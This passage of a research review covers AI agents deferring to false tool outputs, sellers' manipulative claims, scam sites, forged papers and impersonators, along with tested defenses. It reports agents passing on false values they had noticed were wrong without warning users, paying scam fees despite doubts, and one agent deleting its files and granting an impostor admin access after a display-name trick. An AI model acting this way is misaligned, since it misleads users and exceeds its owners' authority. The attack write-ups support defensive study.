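| Code executor | Numbers changed by a factor of 1.01 to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Numbers changed by a factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

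Some of this deference is sensible, since a model's training data may be out of date about who holds an office. But the override rate for plausible errors was 54% even on facts that never change. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. When given the altered results, several instead named Albert II, a monkey that reached space earlier but did not orbit.

Outdated memory can't explain the arithmetic results either. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems on their own, yet adopted the smaller errors on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. Agents were better at catching errors that looked wrong: across all models, they adopted 56% of the smaller errors that kept the right sign and 15% of those that reversed it. An agent is therefore more likely to accept a supplier's false figure if it is close to the true one.

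Resistance to one tool's errors didn't carry over to another's. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted only 5% of the smaller arithmetic errors but 68% of the plausible search errors. Larger models generally adopted fewer errors than smaller ones from the same family. Reasoning before answering also reduced adoption. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length adopted 58% of plausible search errors, compared with 76% for the standard version. It also adopted half as many of the smaller arithmetic errors as the standard version did. In the guessing game described earlier, by contrast, written reasoning moved models further toward the other player's number.

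The researchers also gave four stronger models 90 of the search questions, with plausible errors.

| Model | Correct without search | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models did better than the average of the other 14, but they still gave up a correct answer about a third of the time or more. The test can't rank them because each model answered each question only once, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%. Their makers have since released newer models.

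The search test was harsher than the heater purchase in that the researchers altered the results of every search on a question and removed the correct answer. An agent that searched again would therefore find more support for the false answer. A supplier rarely controls everything an agent can find, and doesn't control the issuer's register.

The problem persisted in longer tasks. When agents had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation, they got about 98% of answers right with accurate tools and 20% to 26% when both tools returned errors. In another test, agents used a sub-agent's report to answer questions about long stories and adopted the planted answer 95% of the time. The report was their only source, and they got just 40% of the questions right without it, so the 95% figure is less worrying than it looks.

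### Noticing the error and reporting it anyway

Agents often showed signs of noticing the errors. Nearly every model ran more programs when the output was false than when it was correct. Yang and colleagues then examined what six models wrote in their reasoning just before giving a planted answer.

In arithmetic, the two Qwen models that reason at length mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these cases. In 73% and 64%, they mentioned the correct value and then reported the false one. The smaller model did this without once warning the user in 355 answers. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that contained planted content included a warning to the user. The share falls to 1.5% without Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in about half of its search cases.

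The six models differed a great deal. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in only 4% of the arithmetic cases, though OpenAI provides summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and these may leave out a passing doubt. A model may also mention the correct value without believing it. It may work out a product by hand, get a number that differs from the program's, and reasonably suspect its own arithmetic. The instructions also told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem, so some models may have thought their job was to pass on its output. Neither explanation excuses failing to mention the conflict, because an agent that is unsure which of two numbers is right can give both.

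In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it hedged more in its first step. An operator who reads an agent's cautious reasoning about a supplier's certificate should therefore check what the agent did next.

### What reduces deference

Yang and colleagues tried three short instructions on six of the models. The first was to compare each result with what the agent already knew, the second was to make a different kind of follow-up check if a result conflicted with that knowledge, and the third was to report conflicting evidence to the user. The table shows how accurate the models were when the tools were right, and how often they adopted plausible or smaller errors when the tools were wrong.

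| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

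Comparing reduced adoption most with search and the sub-agent, but it also led agents to reject correct results. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 91% to 72%. Verifying was safer because it reduced adoption with all three tools and barely lowered accuracy.

The search figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because agents with different instructions ran different searches and did not all see the planted answer on the same questions. On questions where agents saw the planted answer both with and without the instruction, the instruction to compare reduced adoption by 5.3 points and the instruction to verify reduced it by 4.0.

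Verification could hardly have helped more than it did in the search test, because every further search returned the same false answer. In the arithmetic test, however, an agent could have exposed the fault by running a program that printed the number 1, because the researchers changed every number in the output by the same factor. How much an instruction to verify helps a purchasing agent also depends on whether there is a better source to check.

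Reliability labels on the search results had little effect on adoption. A "low" label, with an instruction to consider it, reduced adoption by 4.0 points on matched questions. Without that instruction, no label had a clear effect.

Further training was no more successful. Training models on examples of good answers made them less accurate when results were correct, and made GPT-OSS-20B 12 points more likely to adopt false results. Training models to prefer answers that resist the error over answers that adopt it reduced adoption in all three models tested, but by less than five points. Rewarding correct answers reduced adoption in only one of the three. These experiments used only a few hundred training examples, so larger ones might do better.

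The researchers also applied linear probes to the internal activity of three models and could tell almost perfectly whether an output that the model went on to accept was correct or false. Having this information did not stop the models from accepting false outputs. The researchers then artificially strengthened the signal, which indicates that an output is wrong but not what the right answer is, while the model answered. At a low setting, Qwen3-30B adopted 45% of the errors instead of 58%, and its accuracy on those problems rose from 23% to 29%. At the highest setting it adopted only 3%, but it also got just 10% of problems right when the output was correct. In Gemma-4-31B, even the lowest setting reduced accuracy on the false outputs from 17% to 7%.

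### Whether a tool result carries extra authority

How a claim reaches the agent might matter as well as its content. Yang and colleagues presented six models with the same kinds of errors in three forms: a tool result, something the user had found, and background text under the heading "Context". The table shows how often the models adopted the errors.

| Error in | Tool result | User's message | Background text |
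|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent's summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Program output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

For search results and summaries, the form made little difference, though models adopted search errors somewhat more often when they appeared as background text. For arithmetic, the form made a very large difference. Models almost always rejected a wrong number from a user but accepted it two times in five from the code executor. They may trust programs more than people on arithmetic, which is usually wise. But the comparison also changed whether the agent had a tool, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

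Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tried to isolate the effect of presenting a claim as a tool result, using a made-up task for Claude Opus 5. The model had to choose the color code of a named item from three options, or abstain. Nothing in the conversation identified the correct code. One message stated a code for the item without support, and the experiment varied which message contained it. The table shows how often the model chose the stated code when that code was wrong.

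| Where the code appeared | August 9 | August 13 | August 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | | |
| Earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | |
| Tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | | |
| Plain text announced in advance | | | 60 of 60 |

Whether the model relies on a source seems to depend on whether the user has presented it as material for the task. In the first two runs, the user asked the model to retrieve a record but did not mention the model's own earlier statement, and the model never repeated an unsupported code from that statement. Those runs alone suggest that a tool result has special authority. In the third run, however, the user announced two records, a tool result and a piece of plain text, and told the model to inspect both. The model followed the plain text every time.

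Both rates are so close to 100% that the third run can't show whether one form has slightly more influence than the other. The count also fell from 14 to 7 between the first two runs, four days apart, which shows how unstable such counts are. The model did nothing clearly wrong by using the only code it had, since it could not have known the code was false.

The "unchecked" label may have helped a little. The model had no way to tell right codes from wrong ones, so both kinds of trial can be counted together. It used the code in 25 of 36 trials with a plain tool result and in 18 of 36 with the label, a difference that could be due to chance. The label came with nine other new fields, including notices that retrieval is not verification, so any effect might have come from those.

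A problem with agents' memory prompted Bronder. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the supplier's email, concludes that the certificate is valid, and saves "heater supplier: certified" in its notes. A week later, another agent looks up the supplier in the same notes. The software returns the sentence as a tool result with a record number and a date, so it resembles a database entry, although nobody has checked anything since the email arrived. If the second agent also finds the original email, it may count the two as separate sources. The experiments did not test this sequence, but they suggest that a model asked to consult its notes will often use what it finds. An agent that saves such a note should therefore record who made the claim and whether anyone checked it.

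A separate run before these three gave the model a tool that could verify the item's code. The model used it in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time. These were the easiest conditions, since the instructions invited the model to check, the check was free, and the tool was always right. The result is little evidence of how an agent behaves when it has to think of checking by itself, which a later section covers.

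### The case for trusting tools

A fair objection to warnings against deference is that tools are usually right, and an agent that kept second-guessing its calculator would be less useful. Two studies that give such warnings also contain good evidence for this objection.

Wang and Vemuri (2026) conclude in *When the Tool Decides* that stronger models defer more to a tool. They asked agents to assign research papers to subjects and let them consult a graph neural network, a program trained to classify papers partly from the citations between them. Agents based on the smallest Qwen2.5 model could barely use the tool. Among the others, agreement with the tool rose from 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion.

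That trend comes from small models in a single older family, and nearly all of the rise occurs between the first two sizes. The agreement rate also includes cases where the tool was right. Yang and colleagues counted only false tool results and found that larger models generally deferred less.

Deferring was also mostly the right choice. For three groups of papers, the tool was right 30%, 44% and 71% of the time, while the largest agent was right 16%, 20% and 42% of the time from the papers' titles and abstracts. Agents based on two other models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the tool on 53% and 60% of papers and got 32% and 36% right. If they had always copied the tool, they would have got 49% right.

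Wang and Vemuri object that a lookup of the subjects of linked papers beat the tool in one group, 81% to 71%, but they gave that lookup to a different agent. The agent with the neural network had a score meant to flag the tool's likely mistakes, yet in 83% of cases it made only one call and accepted the answer without checking the score. That is a better reason for concern than the high agreement. A purchasing agent would make the same mistake if it read a supplier's certificate number and didn't check it with the available lookup tool.

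In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang and colleagues measured how much worse an agent performs when it trusts a tool that is wrong. They kept the agent and its instructions the same and varied whether the tool returned correct results, misleading results or no evidence. The scores below are accuracy, except on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Its scores measure overlap with the correct answer, out of 100. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of questions with misleading results above which the agent would do better with no evidence. This assumes that the results for each question are either all correct or all misleading.

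| Model and task | Correct results | No results | Misleading results | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fact-checking | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

Every agent did worse with misleading results than with no results. But a tool would have to return misleading results on more than a fifth of questions to do more harm than good, and few real calculators or search engines are that bad. That threshold was lower for GPT-4o than for Qwen2.5-7B on the same task because GPT-4o answered more questions correctly without the tool, so correct results helped it less and misleading results could hurt it more. Not all of its loss came from accepting false text, since it used nearly all of its eight permitted steps on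 average and may often have run out.

One bad result was much less harmful than a series of them. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, compared with 22.3 without evidence. Filtering out bad results helped only if the model could answer without them. An agent that rejects a supplier's PDF likewise has to find the answer elsewhere.

A tool's record of reliable results is a good reason to trust it in general, but a much weaker reason to trust evidence from a counterparty, because a reliable tool can deliver an unreliable claim. A search engine can work perfectly and still return a supplier's page that contains a false statement. Accidental errors also affect important and unimportant questions alike, whereas a supplier without a certificate has a reason to claim it has one when an order depends on it.

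The experiments with planted errors show how often agents accept false content when they have no reason to suspect its author. An agent that gives less weight to suppliers' claims should accept a false claim from a supplier less often than the same claim from a neutral page. None of these studies measured that difference.

### Fabricated search results

Zhan and colleagues come closer to studying a motivated source, because they imagine an attacker who controls part of what an agent's tools return. However, the agent saw only ordinary-looking results, with no sign that anyone wanted to mislead it.

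In one set of experiments, agents judged whether claims were true after a search returned ten passages. Five models from 2024 gave wrong verdicts 8% of the time when none of the passages were false, 40% when one was, and 58% when five were. These rates leave out cases where the agent declined to decide. Five newer models, tested with five false passages, averaged 42.5%, ranging from 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Newer models seem to resist false text better, but a supplier could influence them without filling the search results with its claims.

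Another set of experiments used fake research papers whose references led back to one another. The newer models followed these circular references in 73% of runs on average, and resistance to false passages did not predict resistance to these traps. A purchasing agent faces a similar danger if a supplier's page links to a "certification partner" whose site links back to the supplier, because the agent could follow every link and read only what the supplier wrote.

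False passages misled the older models most often when they read like neutral news reports. These passages led to wrong verdicts 55% of the time, compared with 42% for formal passages full of citations and 37% for passages that read like rumors.

Agents rejected true claims more often when the wording was cautious. When the researchers changed only the wording, agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims with phrases such as "results suggest" and 6.8% of those with "results prove". The samples are small, so one claim changes the rate by about seven percentage points for most models. Agents were no better at detecting false claims when the wording was confident. If the pattern holds for purchases, a supplier who honestly writes that its certificate "should still be valid" may lose the order to one who falsely states that its certificate is valid.

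## How sellers, customers and strangers sway agents with unchecked claims

Several studies have exposed agents to people or websites with something to gain: sellers describing their own products and their rivals', scam sites asking for payment, shop customers after free goods, and strangers posing as an agent's owner. None tested how agents respond to the same claims from someone with no stake, so the results show how often interested parties get their way but not how much agents discount a claim because its source has a stake.

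### Writing product pages for a model

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) use the term "preference manipulation" for text that a seller writes to make a language model choose its product over a rival's. In one test, they asked Microsoft's AI search engine, Bing Copilot, to choose between invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time. After the researchers added manipulative text to the camera's page, the figure rose to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

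Most of the manipulated web pages hid an instruction to the model, so those results mainly show models following instructions. But some of the manipulation used only descriptions. When GPT-4 and Claude 3 chose among add-on tools that fetch the news, ordinary praise in a tool's description was not enough to get it chosen, but highly exaggerated claims about the tool or its competitors were.

When several sellers manipulated the model at once, sellers as a group received fewer recommendations. Each seller still did better by manipulating the model than by staying honest, so competition alone would not stop the practice. Developers can try to filter out hidden commands, but Nestaas and colleagues saw no clear line between manipulative description and ordinary marketing. Telling them apart might require deciding whether the seller's text is true.

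### One false sentence about a rival

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, study claims that contain no command at all. Their agent writes software and has to install a package, a ready-made piece of code, from a public registry. It sees two entries, each with a description written by the publisher and several fields maintained by the registry. In one example, the fields were:

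| | connreef | poolwarden |
|---|---|---|
| Last published | August 27, 2026 | June 11, 2025 |
| Weekly downloads | 4,210,000 | 61,000 |
| Flagged as abandoned | No | No |

Poolwarden's description also falsely states that poolwarden is the maintained successor to connreef, that work on connreef has stopped, and that connreef's recent releases are only security fixes to an old version. The agent acknowledged that poolwarden's last release was older but installed it anyway, reasoning that the description "makes clear it is the maintained successor".

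The sentence is persuasive partly because it explains away connreef's recent release date, which means little if the releases are only old fixes. But poolwarden's publisher would have a reason to write it whether or not it was true. Suppose the fields alone put the chance that work on connreef has stopped at 5%, and that a rival is 1.5 times as likely to write the sentence if it is true than if it is false. The sentence then raises that chance to only 7%. Raising it to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 19, which might be reasonable for a notice from the registry but not for a competitor's description.

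The main experiment used 24 pairs of invented packages from four ecosystems: PyPI, npm, Go modules and crates.io. Each pair had three versions, which differed in how strongly the fields favored the honest package, for a total of 72 tests. In a first run with six more pairs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 90 tests, and gpt-oss-120b chose it in 66. Neither model chose it when the false sentence was missing.

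Those figures are based on what the models said they would install. When gpt-oss-120b had to call an installation tool, it requested the dishonest publisher's package in 58 of 72 tests. In about a quarter of the tests, it either said it would install the package but didn't request it, or did the reverse. In the same setup, GPT-5.5 never requested the package, while Claude Opus 5 requested it in 43 of 72 tests.

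In 840 tests, 13 models stated which package they would install, and they chose the dishonest publisher's package 50.7% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 87.5% for Mistral Nemo. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Claude Opus 5 chose it 42% of the time, more often than several smaller models, although it and GPT-5.5 took only 24 tests each because of cost.

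The models could have worked out that the publisher had a stake, because the sentence appeared in its own product description. Those that changed their choice gave the sentence too much weight, but they may still have trusted it less than if it had come from the registry. To find out, Louck and colleagues would have had to also test the same sentence in a registry notice.

### Claims that no field contradicts

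False claims had much less effect in a shopping version of the experiment. The task was to choose the product with the better star rating, which was shown on the page. Claims that disputed what the rating meant changed 7% of gpt-oss-120b's choices, and claims about a product's condition or origin changed 3%.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reported a much higher rate for shopping, 73.3% of 90 scenarios. In those scenarios, the seller claimed that the cheaper product had been discontinued and that a more expensive one was its successor. Product listings have no field for whether an item is discontinued, so the agent could not check the claim against them. When Louck and colleagues gave the same scenarios to gpt-oss-120b, the claims changed 39 of the 75 choices they could have changed. Much of the difference between the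 two shopping results therefore comes from the task, not the model.

The earlier paper examined the Agent Payments Protocol, which attaches digital signatures to the user's purchase instructions, the shopping cart and the payment. The signatures show that the user authorized the order and that nobody altered it, but not that the agent chose the product for a good reason.

A false claim can still sway an agent that has a relevant field to consult. In one version of the package test, the instructions told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to choose the package with the more recent publication date and no flag for abandonment. The false sentence still succeeded in 45 of 72 tests, down from all 72 under vaguer instructions. In one case, the model correctly reported that the honest package had the later date and then chose the other one. If a choice depends only on comparing two dates, an operator would do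 better to have ordinary software compare them.

### Why labels and signatures barely helped

An obvious remedy is to tell the model who wrote each description. Louck and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had chosen the dishonest publisher's package every time, by rewriting each description as a quotation from its publisher. They then tried stronger measures. The last column shows how often each measure changed the model's choice between real npm packages with no planted claim.

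| Measure | False claim succeeded | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the speaker | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Name the speaker and warn that descriptions are unverified | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Mark the claim as unverified and not to be used | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Remove the sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Remove the whole description | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

Naming the speaker didn't stop the false claim from swaying the model. The model often repeated that the publisher had made the claim, but then reasoned as though the claim were established. Some models in earlier experiments similarly identified the better track record and then ignored it.

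This test makes it hard for a label to show an effect. Because the model had given in every time before, a label could have lowered its trust considerably without changing any choice. The label also named the publisher but didn't say that the publisher profits when people choose its package over the rival. Models did discount speakers' claims in the experiment with 16 speakers, which stated what each speaker would earn. A label might also work better on a model that is harder to fool.

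Marking the claim worked much better, but the three remaining failures show that a disclaimer can give the publisher's claim the registry's authority when it is meant to weaken it. The model took the disclaimer for an official statement and concluded that the registry was warning it about the honest package.

Digital signatures hardly helped. The false claim succeeded in 69 of 72 tests when the package had a valid signature, compared with 72 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although a signature shows only who published the package, not whether that publisher is right about a competitor.

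### Who may say what about whom

Louck and colleagues also examined 12 published defenses against manipulated agents. Each checks whether a text came from a permitted source, whether it influenced the decision, or whether the resulting action serves the user's goal. The false sentence passes the first test because it comes from the publisher's own entry, and the third because the agent installs a package, as the user wanted. The second test can't single it out because honest descriptions also influence the choice. The researchers ran one of these defenses, AttriGuard, which stopped only 7 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed 24 of 348 honest choices.

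They propose testing for standing instead, meaning whether a speaker is entitled to make a claim about a given subject, whether or not the claim is true. Each claim has four parts: the speaker *s*, as identified by the registry; the subject *u*; the property *p* that the claim is about; and the value *v* that it gives for that property. The rule is:

a claim (*s*, *u*, *p*, *v*) is admissible if *s* = *u*, or if *s* is in AUTHORITY(*p*)

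AUTHORITY(*p*) is the list of parties that the platform authorizes to report property *p* for others. In the example, the speaker is poolwarden, the subject is connreef, the property is maintenance status and the value is "stopped". The claim is inadmissible because poolwarden is not connreef and the registry has not authorized it to report on other packages' maintenance. Software deletes the sentence without needing to check whether work on connreef has stopped, and the agent decides again. The rest of poolwarden's description stays because it is about poolwarden.

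In the heater purchase, the rule would exclude a rival's claim that the supplier's certificate has lapsed, but admit the same claim from the issuer. It would also admit the supplier's claim to be certified, because the supplier is speaking about itself. The rule therefore doesn't protect against the claim that matters most in that purchase. Louck and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that ToolHijacker, which they consider the strongest published attack of this kind, relies on what an attacker writes about its own tool. The rule also doesn't cover text that changes the agent's criteria, such as a statement that only heaters under two kilograms are worth buying.

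An operator could tighten the rule by accepting claims about certificates only from the issuer, so that suppliers could not vouch even for their own certificates. That would work for safety certificates but not for claims that no official body records, such as that a heater is quiet.

Deleting rivals' claims can also remove useful information. A maintainer's honest warning about a security flaw in another package would fail the test unless the platform had authorized that maintainer, or a security team that repeats the warning, to report such flaws. A rival's report that a certificate was withdrawn may also be true, and if the agent can search the issuer's register, it would do better to check the claim there than to delete it.

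### What the check costs

A registry records who published each entry, but the agent usually receives the description as plain text, without that information. To apply the rule, Louck and colleagues gave a second model each entry and its publisher's identity, and asked whether the entry made a claim about the other option. If it did, software found and removed the sentence containing the claim.

The check flagged six of 645 pairs of real package and product descriptions, or 0.9%. Three of the five flagged npm descriptions made claims about another package, such as one that called its package a faster replacement for a competitor. The other two npm flags came from confusing similar names. Removing the flagged descriptions did not change the agent's choice in any of the five cases.

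In a direct comparison with other defenses, the check and removal together stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. The check itself added about 13% to the cost of a decision. Removing sentences without first requiring a flag changed 0.9% of honest choices with one model and 2.6% with another. When this version removed text, only 28% to 42% of the publisher's description remained on average, and about half of the removed passages that the researchers inspected were honest statements about the publisher's own package.

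Individual flags are also less reliable than the low overall rate suggests. Two models ran the same check on 600 pairs. One flagged six and the other flagged four, with only two pairs in common. An operator could use the flags to decide which entries need attention, but a flag doesn't prove that a publisher did something wrong.

Removing the false claim was less effective across the panel of 13 models. Of the 426 choices in which the claim had swayed the model, 44 (10.3%) stayed the same after removal. Not all of these are failures of the method, because 28 stayed the same even when the researchers removed the whole description. One model, for example, repeatedly confused the earlier of two dates with the later. Still, Louck and colleagues had predicted that the problem would persist in at most one model, but it persisted in seven.

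They also tested the check against an attacker that knew how it worked. The attacker could easily write text that passed, but this text was usually too vague to persuade and changed only 1.7% of decisions. The test used only one decision-making model, and more persistent attackers might do better. It is also unclear how common such attacks are. The researchers invented the packages and the false claims because showing that a real publisher's claim is false would require investigating the competitor.

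### Paying scam sites despite doubts

On a scam website, the agent deals directly with the party that will receive its money. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings, on their own computers. They gave agents running on six recent models ordinary requests to carry out on these sites.

The agents paid, handed over the requested information or otherwise completed the scam in 22% of runs. GPT-5.6 Luna did so least often, at 11%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash most often, at 35%. On legitimate sites built the same way, the agents completed at least 94% of their tasks.

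In 45% of the runs in which a scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent noted that a site was charging 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100 roubles, but paid the fee anyway. When the researchers asked whether each site was legitimate or a scam, the agents recognized 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had previously deceived them, and mislabeled at most 9% of the legitimate sites as scams. But the question suggested the possibility of fraud, so the agents may not have recognized the same risks while they were working.

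Agents that expressed a concern and then went ahead usually gave the user's request as their reason, but a user who approves a purchase has not approved terms the seller adds later. Some agents treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it, even one the user had never heard of. In the heater purchase, such an agent would pay the supplier an unexpected "certificate activation fee" because the order was still within budget.

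The agents were much more careful with secrets than with money. They went ahead in 28% of runs on sites that requested a payment, compared with 2% on sites that requested passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

A one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams reduced the scam success rate by 24 percentage points in the three models tested. It also lowered the task completion rate on legitimate sites by three points, a much smaller side effect than a similar warning had in the experiments with hidden advisers. Telling agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. Agents opened a page with reviews, terms, contact details or information about the company in only 13 of the 492 runs in which a scam succeeded. When the researchers allowed two models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs.

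Real scams may be harder to spot than those in the test, because Wu and colleagues made sure a warning sign appeared before the final step and had to add one on about half of the sites. On the other hand, the user had sent the agent to each site, which may have looked like an endorsement. The researchers didn't test people on the same sites, so the results don't show whether a human assistant would have done better.

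### Handing over data to suspicious sites

Older models were far less careful with personal data in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 91 scam sites and gave a user's details, including a social security number, a payment card and a password, to agents running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout.

| Guidance in the prompt | Sessions in which sensitive data reached the attacker |
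|---|---|
| None | 72.7% |
| A privacy reminder | 62.4% |
| A checklist of phishing signs | 51.9% |
| Stop before submitting and ask whether the site is safe | 49.4% |

With the strongest guidance, agents still gave sensitive data to a site in 35.9% of the sessions in which they called it suspicious. Suspicion seems to have helped somewhat, since the rate across all sessions with that guidance was 49.4%. It may also have come too late in some cases. Llama 4 Scout had already submitted the data when it made the remark that gave the paper its title.

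Roy and colleagues report that the same agents leaked nothing on ten legitimate sites, and take this as evidence that agents don't fill in every form. But they count a leak only when data reaches an attacker, and a legitimate site has no attacker to receive it, so the result may be weak evidence of how the agents behave.

The contrast with the 2% in *ScamWorld* probably reflects some progress, since its models are newer, but the tasks also differed. Roy and colleagues gave agents a full profile to use, and some of their sites contained instructions aimed at the agent. Countdown timers and other signs of urgency made no clear difference in comparisons of otherwise matching sites.

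Both studies suggest putting the safeguard at the final action instead of relying on the agent to act on its doubts. Before a payment, for example, ordinary software could compare the payee, amount and any added fees with what the user approved. This check would stop an unexpected fee or a transfer to a stranger even if the agent had dismissed its doubts. It would not detect a false certificate from an approved supplier who charged the approved price.

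### Customers with forged papers

Agents that deal with real people also face customers who keep trying until something works. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. Many of its customers were employees who enjoyed testing it. When the staff voted on a name for another agent that would be the shop's chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. Claudius then became confused about what the vote was for and announced that a different employee had been elected the actual chief executive, and the project's organizers had to step in.

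Joanna Stern's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025, republished by To Vima) describes a similar trial run by journalists. One journalist told the first version of Claudius, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that it had broken a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut all prices to zero when he demanded that it stop charging for goods.

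The second version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a supervisor, an agent called Seymour Cash. It resisted persuasion for a while, until a reporter presented a PDF that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She added false minutes in which the board suspended the supervisor's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to the supervisor, who accepted it after the two agents discussed it, and everything became free again.

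The forged papers claimed to come from a board, but they were delivered by a customer who stood to get free snacks. Under the standing rule, she was not entitled to report the board's decisions. The supervisor could not independently confirm the decision either, because it had heard about it from Claudius. Anthropic says the supervisor had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same underlying model. In Anthropic's own shop, the supervisor had approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

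Anthropic and Andon Labs, the startup that built the shop's systems, suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its instructions as its context filled up. Anthropic also said that the model in the trial had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. In its own report, Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act like a friend who wants to be nice. Any of these explanations could be right, and the giveaway alone doesn't show whether the agents believed the board papers or went along with a determined customer.

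These cases show that such failures can happen, even with a second agent in charge. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because the testers were trying to cause trouble and nobody counted their failed attempts. The cause is also unclear, because the second version of the shop had both a different model and different management. Nobody tried the same forged papers on a person who had nothing to gain.

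Fixed procedures helped Anthropic's shop more than the supervisor did. The company had Claudius use its research tools to check prices and delivery times before answering requests for new products. Its quotes rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. A similar procedure for board decisions might require confirmation from someone on a list that customers can't edit.

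### Strangers who claim to be in charge

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents that anyone on a chat server could talk to. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 testing agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an owner, an email account and access to a computer. The team wanted to show that failures can happen, not to measure how often. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The makers of the agent software warn against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly, as this setup did.

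The agents often did what strangers asked if the request didn't look harmful. One stranger complained about a lost email, said time was running out and asked for a list of recent messages. The agent sent 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number that appeared in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the email itself.

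In the impersonation test, a researcher changed his display name on the chat service Discord to match the agent's owner's. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent no longer had the earlier conversation and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and configuration files and gave the impostor administrative access.

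Discord users set their own display names and can change them, but Discord assigns their user IDs. As with package publishers, the platform had a record of who was speaking, but the agent didn't always use it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's permanent instructions. It would be safer still for ordinary software to check the ID before allowing a sensitive action, so that security doesn't depend on the agent checking it.

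A false claim can also spread once an agent has accepted it. In a later test, a researcher posed as the same owner and told the agent that a named person was planning violence. The agent emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list and to others. Within minutes, several recipients were asking about the claim, which had reached them from an agent they knew rather than from the stranger who made it up.

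Two other agents resisted an impostor, but their reasoning was poor. A researcher emailed them from his own address, claiming to be their owner and saying that someone had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the email as a trick. To make sure, they messaged the owner's Discord account and were told that the owner still controlled it. But a thief in control of the account would have said the same, so the reply had a likelihood ratio of about 1. The agents then treated each other's agreement as further support, although both were relying on the same Discord account. A useful check would have needed a channel the supposed thief didn't control, such as a phone number the owner had given them earlier.

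## When agents check a claim before relying on it

In the scam experiments, the two models that were free to consult other websites never did so in 100 runs. Skipping a check can be sensible, because checks take time and sometimes money. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much the agent stands to lose and whether the answer could change its decision.

### What a check is worth

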